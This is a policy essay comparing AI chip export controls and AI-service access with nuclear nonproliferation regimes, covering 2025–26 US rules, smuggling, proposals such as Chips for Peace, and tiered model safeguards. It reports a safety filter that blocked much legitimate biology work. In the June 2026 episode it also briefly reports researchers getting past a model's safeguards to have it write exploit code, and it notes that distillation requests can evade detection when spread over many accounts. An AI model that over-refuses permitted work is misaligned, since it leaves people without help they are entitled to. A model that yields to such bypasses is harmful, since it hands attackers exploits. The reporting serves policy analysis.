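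Inference depends heavily on fast memory because a language model generates its answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the model's weights for each token. For a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, the H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights but only about half a millisecond to perform the roughly 140 billion operations on them. It could therefore generate up to 57 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 48 for the H100. Operators who serve many people at once can use each reading of the weights for dozens of answers. The H100 is then faster because arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

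The H20 therefore allowed a lot of inference but held back large training runs, which process huge batches and depend on arithmetic speed. This does little to separate civilian from military use, since armies and hospitals both run finished models. Training and inference have also become harder to tell apart, because developers now improve models by having them attempt problems many times and rewarding the successful attempts. Much of the computing in this kind of training goes into generating the attempts, which is inference.

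The United States began to require a licence for sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, relented in July, and loosened its rules for more powerful chips in January 2026. Until then, applications to sell those chips to China had faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The bureau gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, which makes it nearly seven times as powerful as the H20. The MI325X is just below both limits, with about 20,900 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, which suggests that officials based the limits on chips already on sale rather than on an estimate of danger.

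In July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China was also limiting imports. It approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, but most of each company's American-licensed allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company gave no reason and had no plans for further shipments. At the end of 2026, American policy still allows these sales, but Nvidia is not making any.

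### Quotas for countries and data centres

A limit on the speed of each chip does not stop a buyer from getting more computing power by ordering more chips. In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to limit totals through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Buyers in the United States and 18 allied countries would have had almost free access, though Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes that some would have had to promise not to transfer chips or rent them out beyond that group. China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have remained shut out. Each of the remaining countries, among them India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, would have received an allowance of about 790 million TPP up to 2027, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s. A government could have doubled its allowance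 by agreeing on security terms with Washington, which is the closest American chip policy has come to the peaceful-use bargain.

Operators of large data centres could also apply for approved status. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could get "universal" approval to build in many countries, and companies from elsewhere could get "national" approval, with TPP limits, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

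A separate exception for small orders allowed each customer outside the embargoed countries to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s. Officials allowed this because they thought it was too little to pose a significant security risk. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the exception did not apply to sales through distributors. Excluding these sales would have made it harder to assemble a large cluster from many small purchases. A university could have bought a research cluster under the exception without anyone having to judge what the research was for.

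The national allowances were much cruder. India, with 1.4 billion people, received as much as Switzerland, with nine million. The allowance would have been tight for a populous country's civilian economy, but a country that put all of it into one cluster could still have done a very large training run, of about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% of the chips' theoretical speed.

The caps were never tested in practice. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster recounts. It formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

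The November rule applies a quantity limit to rented chips. Since 2009 the US government had held that selling computing time over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. That group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Officials decide each application on its merits. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

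Exporters also need a licence to send any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

The table converts the main limits into H100s.

| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023, one chip | 4,800 | 0.3 |
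| January 2026, one chip eligible for case-by-case sale to China | 21,000 | 1.3 |
| November 2026, data centre serving companies from embargoed countries | 12,000,000 | 758 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, small orders per customer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, national allowance to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |

### What a data centre can do with 12 million TPP

Suppose that a Chinese developer rents 758 H100s, the most that fit under the November threshold, and trains one model on them for 90 days. If the chips run at 40% of their theoretical speed, which is good going for a large run, the total is:

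758 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Because the threshold counts TPP, the result is the same for newer chips. About 333 of Nvidia's B200s, at 36,000 TPP each, would provide the same total performance.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually full details of how it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The same method gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025. A single quarter of computing at the threshold would therefore cover 70–80% of the main training run for one of the best Chinese models of that period. By DeepSeek's own figures, training V3 on 2,048 H800s took a total of about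 2.8 million chip-hours, which 758 chips would need five months to match.

Larger training runs would take too long on the 758 chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would occupy the chips for more than two years. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which several governments considered extra scrutiny, would take more than ten years. Frontier developers have since passed that level.

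The same chips can serve many people when used for inference. If they run a 70-billion-weight model at only 10% of their theoretical speed, they can process about 535,000 tokens a second, or 46 billion a day. At 1,000 tokens for a question and its answer, that is 46 million exchanges a day, enough for 23 million people to have two each. The real number would be lower because demand would be concentrated in the daytime. Agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more tokens. If a task takes a million tokens, the chips can complete 46,000 tasks a day, which would be enough for a few large companies but not for a country.

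The threshold allows a national chatbot, a hospital network's image analysis, and the training of a model that would have been competitive a year or two ago. It stops a company from renting a frontier training cluster at a single site without a licence. It could also interrupt commercial services that rely heavily on agents, and more so as the use of agents grows. Military users below the threshold can run anything civilians can.

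Unlike the chips' speed, the threshold also affects training and inference differently. The limit covers the combined total of "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. A company can stay under the limit by dividing inference among many separate sites, because each user's question can be processed independently, but it cannot easily divide a training run this way. The rule therefore encourages Chinese developers to move towards training at home and running inference abroad, as the research firm SemiAnalysis expects them to do, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

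### Who owns the buyer and what the chips are for

The US government has also tried to identify trustworthy customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) allowed approved data centres abroad to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The bureau called AI a "quintessential dual-use technology" and said it hoped exports would spread benefits including remote healthcare and teaching in places short of qualified teachers.

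H200 sales to China also depend on vetting. An exporter must certify that enough chips remain available in the United States and have a third party test the product there (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The importer must screen its customers, including anyone who rents the chips remotely, and turn away those with ties to foreign militaries (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Much of the checking is therefore left to the Chinese importer, which has a commercial interest in approving customers. Nuclear exporters don't rely on a reactor's owner in this way, because IAEA inspectors can visit the site.

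The American rules increasingly depend on where a company is headquartered, which is easier to check than what it intends. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, points out that the January policy of case-by-case review does not cover Chinese-owned companies outside China, which still face a presumption of refusal. A Chinese company could therefore apply for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai on better terms than for one in Malaysia. A headquarters test also blocks all civilian use by the companies it covers, regardless of their conduct.

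The November rule makes one exception based on purpose. Data centres may provide any amount of compute for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos to show each user, because the bureau does not think these pose the same security threat. Social media and online shopping companies are very large users of AI chips, so the exception covers a substantial civilian use, and it is the nearest thing in the chip rules to an assured peaceful use. But chips that rank videos one month can train a language model the next with only a change of software. Vaynman and Volpe would call this a fast conversion. Morrison Foerster notes that a later switch to a controlled use requires a new licence, but that requirement works only if the data centre's owner notices the switch and reports it.

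All these tests assume that the chips stay with the declared customer. SemiAnalysis has collected evidence that many do not. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to a million chips, or about a thousand times the November threshold.

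Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it shipped them, so the gap mostly represents servers that passed through other countries. Some of these were ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the rest contain AI chips, because servers arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each. This evidence is indirect and comes from a company that sells such data. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate also relies on private sources, but the leak is large even if that estimate is several times too high.

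The November rule has not ended the trade. A reseller reported that sales of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips surged after the rule appeared, and a vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Higher prices are some evidence that controls have an effect. The black-market price of B300 systems had already reached $2.8 million in early November, after Nvidia told its cloud partners abroad that at least 51% of their customers' business must be non-Chinese (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from China.

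### Limits on linking chips

Belfield discusses the more technical option of limiting how fast chips can exchange data. The limit would apply to the chip itself, so it would not depend on knowing the customer.

The idea relies on training needing much more communication between chips than inference does. To train a large model, developers spread the work over thousands of chips, which have to combine the adjustments they have each calculated after every batch. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, the adjustments come to at least 140 gigabytes per batch. A connection of 50 gigabytes a second carries that in about three seconds. At one gigabyte a second it takes 140 seconds, and over 100,000 batches the chips would spend 162 days waiting. During inference, a model of this size fits on one or two chips, and only a few kilobytes of text go in and out. A manufacturer could let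 the eight chips in one server communicate at full speed and slow down the connections between servers. Belfield suggests that suppliers could export such chips to countries where they would not send ordinary ones.

The H800 was an unintended test of a mild limit on chip-to-chip speed. That speed was less than half of the H100's, and DeepSeek's engineers worked around this with their own communication software when they trained V3. A useful limit would have to be far tighter, and it would face two problems. First, researchers are developing ways to train with much less frequent communication between chips, and Belfield lists advances in distributed training among the things that would weaken his proposals. Second, the largest models have outgrown eight chips. Nvidia now sells systems that join 72 chips partly to run such models efficiently, and a limit that broke up those systems would make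 civilian inference slower and more expensive.

Limits on linking chips together are still the best of these options for allowing civilian inference while preventing large training runs. They would not prevent military inference, and a determined government with its own engineers might remove them.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's larger proposal adds inspection by an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, which would set safety standards for frontier AI and check whether countries follow them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the "NPT for AI" of his title, member states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. This condition copies Article III of the NPT, which makes nuclear exports depend on safeguards. Members would also agree not to use their own chips for excessively risky training runs.

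He expects the system to develop in stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and sellers record every transfer in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it.
2. Every holder becomes responsible for passing the chip on properly, and auditors visit a random sample of sellers and data centres.
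3. Manufacturers build in security features. One would check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip thousands of kilometres from where it should be would answer noticeably late. Another would make the chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a signed permission.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries outside the agency's system.

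The agreement would need few members at first, because American, Taiwanese, Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies control the critical steps in making these chips. It would also affect few products. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Inspectors could visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen racks only for tampering with the monitoring equipment, which would protect trade secrets better than inspecting the models.

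The main attraction of such an agreement over the existing controls is that an excluded country could import chips for any permitted purpose once it accepted the standards and the agency confirmed that it was complying. Belfield makes this point in response to the worry that an agreement would antagonise China. He acknowledges that critics might call the system unfair on the same grounds as the NPT, and that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

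The proposal has weaknesses. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found relatively little smuggling, but if the SemiAnalysis estimate is anywhere near right, a registry would start with a great many chips already missing. He thought the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China, the country that matters most to the present controls. The supplier cartel may not last, since every country outside it has a reason to back a Chinese alternative. The agency would also have to decide which training runs are too risky, and nobody can measure a model the way an inspector measures enrichment.

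Before the November rule took effect, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted alone, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Why compute has no significant quantity

IAEA inspectors plan their visits around a fixed amount of material, such as 25 kg of uranium-235. Kamel (2024) argues in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* that the equivalent for compute "will always be a moving target" because it depends on how good the algorithms are.

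Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is about 43 times what the 758 chips can do in 90 days. If improved methods halved the compute needed each year, those chips could produce an equally capable model in 90 days after about five and a half years, without any change in the hardware or the law. Nuclear weapons designers have also learned to use less material, and the IAEA's figures are partly a convention. But physics sets a minimum amount of uranium needed for an explosion, and nobody has found a comparable minimum for the compute needed for AI.

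Copying models further weakens any fixed limit, because a country that could never train a model can still run one whose weights are public or stolen. Suppliers also cannot make compute unsuitable for military use the way they can denature uranium.

Many military uses also need very little compute. Software that steers a drone or finds vehicles in a photograph can run on a chip small enough to fit in the drone. Any limit low enough to block these uses would also deny hospitals a useful amount of compute, so chip limits can't be justified as a way to keep AI out of foreign armies in general.

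Supporters of compute limits can accept all this and still defend the narrower aim of slowing the largest projects. Belfield projects that a frontier training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ operations and use tens of millions of H100-equivalents drawing about five gigawatts. A threshold that is off by a factor of three hardly matters for a project that large. All the restricted chips that SemiAnalysis believes are in China would draw less than a third as much power as one such site, even if their scattered owners pooled them. Smuggled chips also lose value quickly because each new generation makes the last one less competitive, so a country has to keep evading the controls.

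Such a threshold needs regular revision, and regulators have to decide what should guide the changes. If they want to catch only the largest projects, they should raise it as hardware improves, as Belfield recommends. If they are worried about a particular dangerous ability, they should lower it as algorithms improve, though it will then catch more and more ordinary users. US policy has not closely followed either approach. The United States tightened its limits in 2023, relaxed them for China in January 2026 after what Reuters describes as months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and tightened them again for rented chips ten months later. A coarse threshold can delay the largest training runs, but only if governments revise it for that purpose.

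## Supplying AI services instead of chips

The United Arab Emirates gets electricity from four reactors without owning any plant that could make bomb material. An AI supplier can similarly let another country use AI while keeping the chips, the model weights or both. If such services provide most of the benefit a country would get from its own chips, step 3 of the argument against nuclear-style restrictions fails, because a supplier could deny compute without denying the economic benefit.

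A supplier of AI services has closer control than any exporter of reactor fuel. The exporter ships fuel to the customer, who can store it for years. The AI supplier sends only answers, and it can read each request, refuse it or close the account the same day.

### The rungs of access

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems and sharing the money that AI earns. Resource sharing and access sharing together make up a scale of five levels. At higher levels, the recipient gains independence and the supplier generally loses control.

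| What the country receives | Benefit | Control the supplier keeps | Military use still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished application, such as software that reads X-rays | One ready-made service that needs few technical staff | Chooses the task, sees the use, can withdraw the service | Little beyond the same task in a military setting |
| Model access over the internet | Local companies can build products on a leading model | Filters requests, keeps records, can suspend accounts | Planning, translation, programming and analysis that resemble civilian work |
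| Rented compute | Developers can train and run models of their choice | Sets the amount, sees how heavily customers use it, can cut it off | Any model the customer brings, and training up to the size of the rental |
| Open weights | Users can adapt a model and keep it indefinitely | Only what the developer left out in training | Anything the model can do, as far as the user's chips allow |
| Owned chips | Free choice of models and data | Terms of sale, later deliveries and any built-in locks | Everything, including secret training |

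Finished applications separate civilian benefit from military capability most cleanly. An army could use software that reads chest X-rays to help treat soldiers, but not to plan an offensive. Dennis and colleagues recommend narrow tools for health and farming as a low-risk place to start. These applications also offer the narrowest benefit, because the supplier decides which jobs the software does. Businesses can choose the jobs themselves if they reach a general model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. A defence contractor can do the same, and its request to schedule lorries looks much the same as one from a civilian business.

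Few commanders would trust a foreign API with a war plan, because the supplier could read their requests and cut them off in a crisis. Remote services therefore separate some military use from civilian use without anyone having to judge a customer's purpose. The separation is imprecise, since hospitals and tax offices also have records they would rather not send abroad, and an army can still use a foreign service for routine work.

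Companies that rent out compute see less of what their customers do than companies that rent out a model. Dennis and colleagues distinguish providers that rent bare machines from those that add ready-made tools and software. Customers who want to build something unusual prefer bare machines. A provider could still classify what customers are running to check that nobody is training a high-risk model, but a very large training run is easier to recognise than a military one. The American remote-access threshold of November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of rented compute.

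Users of an open-weight model don't have to rely on its developer, but they still need hardware to run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, in the three-trillion class, meaning that it has about three trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights take up 3,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least 38 of them to hold one copy, plus memory for the calculations. A university with a hundred such chips could run the model, but a clinic with an ordinary server would need a much smaller one.

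Many countries have no such chips to rent at home. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a survey that found public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which companies rent out computing, in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered GPUs. The survey classed countries with chips suited to training as the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to inference as the "Compute South", and the rest as the "Compute Desert".

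Countries that use AI services avoid the cost of hardware but still pay for the service. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a million input tokens and a million output tokens from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model when they wrote, cost $18, or about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. At its November 2026 prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $48 for the same quantity, or 24% in India and 45% in Ethiopia on the same income figures. However, the price of any fixed level of ability falls very fast. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a more than 280-fold drop in two years for performance equal to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. A poor country can therefore afford older models long before it can afford the latest ones, provided that its people are online, but about a third of the world's population lacks reliable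 internet access.

Sharing money instead of AI gives recipients no model to misuse, and they can spend it on whatever they need most. Dennis and colleagues discuss a global fund, a tax on AI profits to increase foreign aid, and the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous future profits. Of the options, sharing money is the least likely to happen on a large scale. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income. Cash also doesn't make a country's own companies and public services better at using AI.

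### Proposals to exchange access for restraint

Commercial access comes with no promise attached. In 2024, O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, set out how the United States and its allies could make one. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, named the plan after Eisenhower's speech and built it from three commitments:

1. Safety regulation: members hold frontier AI on their territory to common standards, which cover only risks of global catastrophe.
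2. Benefit-sharing: the states that gain most from frontier AI pay for programmes that spread the gains to other members, especially in poorer regions.
3. Nonproliferation: members coordinate export controls on chips, and perhaps on large amounts of cloud computing and dangerous model weights, so that outsiders cannot undercut the other two commitments.

Each commitment supports the others. Benefit-sharing compensates members for accepting regulation, and a state expelled for breaking the rules would lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe would open membership to most states willing to accept the terms, but he doesn't decide whether to admit only democracies.

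On paper, this is a firmer promise than Article IV of the NPT, which asks suppliers to facilitate exchange but leaves the terms to them. O'Keefe wants recipients to lead the drafting of the benefit-sharing commitments. They could choose from subsidised access to models, help with adapting them, chips reserved for inference, training for local staff, and cash. He argues that the offer has to be generous because many developing countries think the IAEA's aid fell short of its aims, and because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

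O'Keefe's main worry about benefit-sharing is that a state could collect chips or weights and then leave the agreement with them. He wants benefits that are "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection". These aims are in tension. A supplier can cut off API access to a state that cheats, but it can just as easily cut off a state that has kept its word. Supplying weights or chips protects the recipient if the supplier breaks the agreement, but exposes the supplier if the recipient breaks it.

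*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might use AI's benefits as a bargaining tool, gives more attention to the risk that the supplier will break its promises. It lists ways to limit the recipient's gains, such as offering models one to three generations old, slowing them down, or providing compute that works only for inference. It also distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. If Washington asked Beijing to stop developing the most advanced AI, monitored access to American models would probably not be enough, because China would have traded its own programme for something the United States could later switch off.

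Offers of AI services are therefore more likely to win small concessions than large ones. A country with no frontier developer gives up little by adopting safety rules for frontier developers, so cheap access to good models may well persuade it to adopt them. Treaties, outside inspectors and changes made in small, reversible steps can make a promise more believable. However, the essay warns that a state with a large enough lead in AI might be able to break any promise without serious consequences, and that other governments might refuse a deal for that reason.

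American politicians would need persuading as well. *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a comment in JOLT Digest, the online edition of a Harvard law journal, supports Chips for Peace but asks what the United States would gain by sharing its best technology with countries that might give nothing back or even use it against American allies. It also warns that excluded states could form a rival bloc once they make their own chips, and recommends inviting countries that could become independent, even if they are not close partners. That is sensible bargaining, but those countries also have the least need for a service.

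A supplier's motives for sharing AI affect what it will offer. Dennis and colleagues identify three motives: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the supplier's own foreign-policy aims. Cheap services suit growth. Self-determination requires weights, compute or chips, because a country that only rents services has little say over how the model develops. A government seeking influence has reason to prefer that recipients stay dependent, which is what advocates of self-determination want to avoid. Dennis and colleagues also describe an especially cynical possibility, in which a powerful state restricts technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offers to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions.

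An international agency could reduce this conflict by providing the benefits itself. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) examines what AI governance can learn from the IAEA, which both promotes and controls nuclear technology. Countries with no frontier AI have little reason to fund an agency that only inspects other countries' data centres, but they might join one that also gave them compute or models. However, the agency could end up promoting what it should restrain. Law and Ho cite Brown and Kaplow's study, which linked the IAEA's fuel-cycle assistance to the pursuit of weapons, and Fuhrmann's broader study of civilian nuclear agreements.

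That evidence supports choosing the level of assistance carefully more than it supports rejecting the double mandate. An AI agency could freely promote applications and monitored access to models, and treat help with large training clusters as the equivalent of nuclear fuel-cycle aid. It could distribute access more fairly than a single government might, but it could not guarantee the supply, because it would have to obtain the models from a few companies in a few countries.

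### One model with two sets of safeguards

Remote access also lets a supplier give different customers different access to a model's abilities. Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

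Anthropic introduced this arrangement with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests and the models' responses. When a classifier flags a risky request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Such a line is hard to draw in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers both begin by looking for flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, ambiguous ones and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. The margin makes the filter harder to defeat, since a user who gets slightly past it usually reaches only harmless work, but it also blocks some legitimate requests from programmers.

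The safety margin can also be much too wide. Ana Maria Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Such a large cut suggests that the original filter mostly stopped legitimate biology. It also shows an advantage of services over exported goods, since the supplier can correct a badly set restriction for every customer at once.

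These safeguards separate especially dangerous work from ordinary work, not military use from civilian use. An army planning its supply routes would not trigger a biology filter, but a public-health laboratory studying a virus might. The NPT draws a similar line by banning nuclear explosives but allowing submarine reactors. A supplier mainly worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons can still use these safeguards to serve a foreign economy with relatively little interference. They are much less useful to a supplier that wants to deny a rival's armed forces any help at all.

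### Removing an ability before release

Developers of open-weight models cannot rely on a filter on their own machines, because each user runs a separate copy of the model. They can instead try to leave the dangerous ability out. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro as fears of AI-powered hacking grew. The company removed cyberattack material from the training data before publishing the weights.

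Removing a single skill from an AI model is hard. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the removal and 33% for its predecessor. The removal took away 9.5 percentage points, while the other improvements between the two models added 57.5. This is probably because a model that understands software well enough to write and repair it can also find ways to break it. A score on one test does not measure how much damage an attacker could do, and the removal may have eliminated some of the most dangerous techniques, but the published model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

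Moonshot's approach is the closest AI equivalent so far to denaturing uranium, and a capable recipient can reverse either one. Users can undo the safeguards on downloadable models, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The AI version is also weaker before anyone reverses it, because Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about nine-tenths of its score, whereas uranium diluted to 4.5% cannot explode until someone enriches it again.

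### What customers can learn from the answers

Even if a supplier keeps a model's weights at home, customers can copy some of the model's ability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Each answer is a worked example, and with enough good examples a developer can train a rival model to respond in a similar way. The nearest nuclear parallel is the plutonium in used reactor fuel, which also reaches the customer as a by-product of a civilian service. However, an AI supplier cannot get its answers back the way a fuel supplier can ask for the return of used fuel.

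On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

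Suppliers have started to treat distillation as a safeguards problem. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain distillation requests to a weaker model, along with some requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Distillation requests are hard to identify because each one can look like an ordinary question, and a determined company can spread its questions over many accounts. Distillation requires chips to train the new model, so limits on compute still have some effect. But a supplier that offers a service instead of chips should expect some of the model's ability to pass to its customers.

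### The withdrawal of June 2026

The main risk for the customer is that the service stops. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models running.

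Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models, including an earlier Kimi, could find them too. The company had an obvious interest in minimising the problem. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so foreign customers had no official explanation to compare with Anthropic's.

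Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), an Associated Press report, says only US-based organisations with government approval regained access to Mythos 5 at that point. Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners.

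The episode caused limited direct harm because few businesses could have come to depend on a model in three days, and foreign customers could go back to the older Claude models they had used the week before. It is better evidence of what the US government can do than of the harm a long interruption would cause. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict foreigners' access to frontier models.

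Foreign governments should be most concerned that they did nothing to cause the interruption. When nuclear suppliers have cut off a customer, the reason has usually been a dispute with that customer, as with Canada and India. The June order affected every foreign country because of a security report about an American product, so a state could not have protected itself by being a good ally or accepting inspection. Dennis and colleagues had warned that a supplier might threaten to revoke access to coerce a dependent country, but the withdrawal showed that a country can lose access even when nobody is trying to coerce it.

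A country also has less time to react when its AI service is cut off than when its nuclear fuel is. If a fuel supplier stops deliveries, the reactor keeps running on the fuel already inside it, and the owner can look for another seller or, in some cases, turn to the IAEA's fuel bank. An AI supplier can end service the same day it decides to. The customer cannot stockpile answers to questions that have not yet come up, and there is no international reserve of model access.

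The rules have not become much more predictable since June. OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers at the administration's request. In early August, the administration reportedly finalised a framework for reviewing frontier models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A foreign government planning to build public services on American models therefore cannot read the conditions under which Washington might delay or withdraw those models. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models abroad.

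### Relying on services or owning capacity

The economic case for relying on AI services is strong. A customer gets a leading model without building a data centre, hiring the scarce engineers who can run one, or replacing the chips every few years. Dennis and colleagues think most people almost certainly do not need to develop their own systems to benefit from AI. A country that owns chips is not self-sufficient, because it still has to import the next generation. Only the few countries that already have some advanced manufacturing could realistically make their own.

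Services also suit a cautious supplier. A government that can monitor how foreigners use a model, and cut off their access, can risk offering a better model than it would give away. If it had to choose between releasing the weights and sharing nothing, it might withhold its most capable systems.

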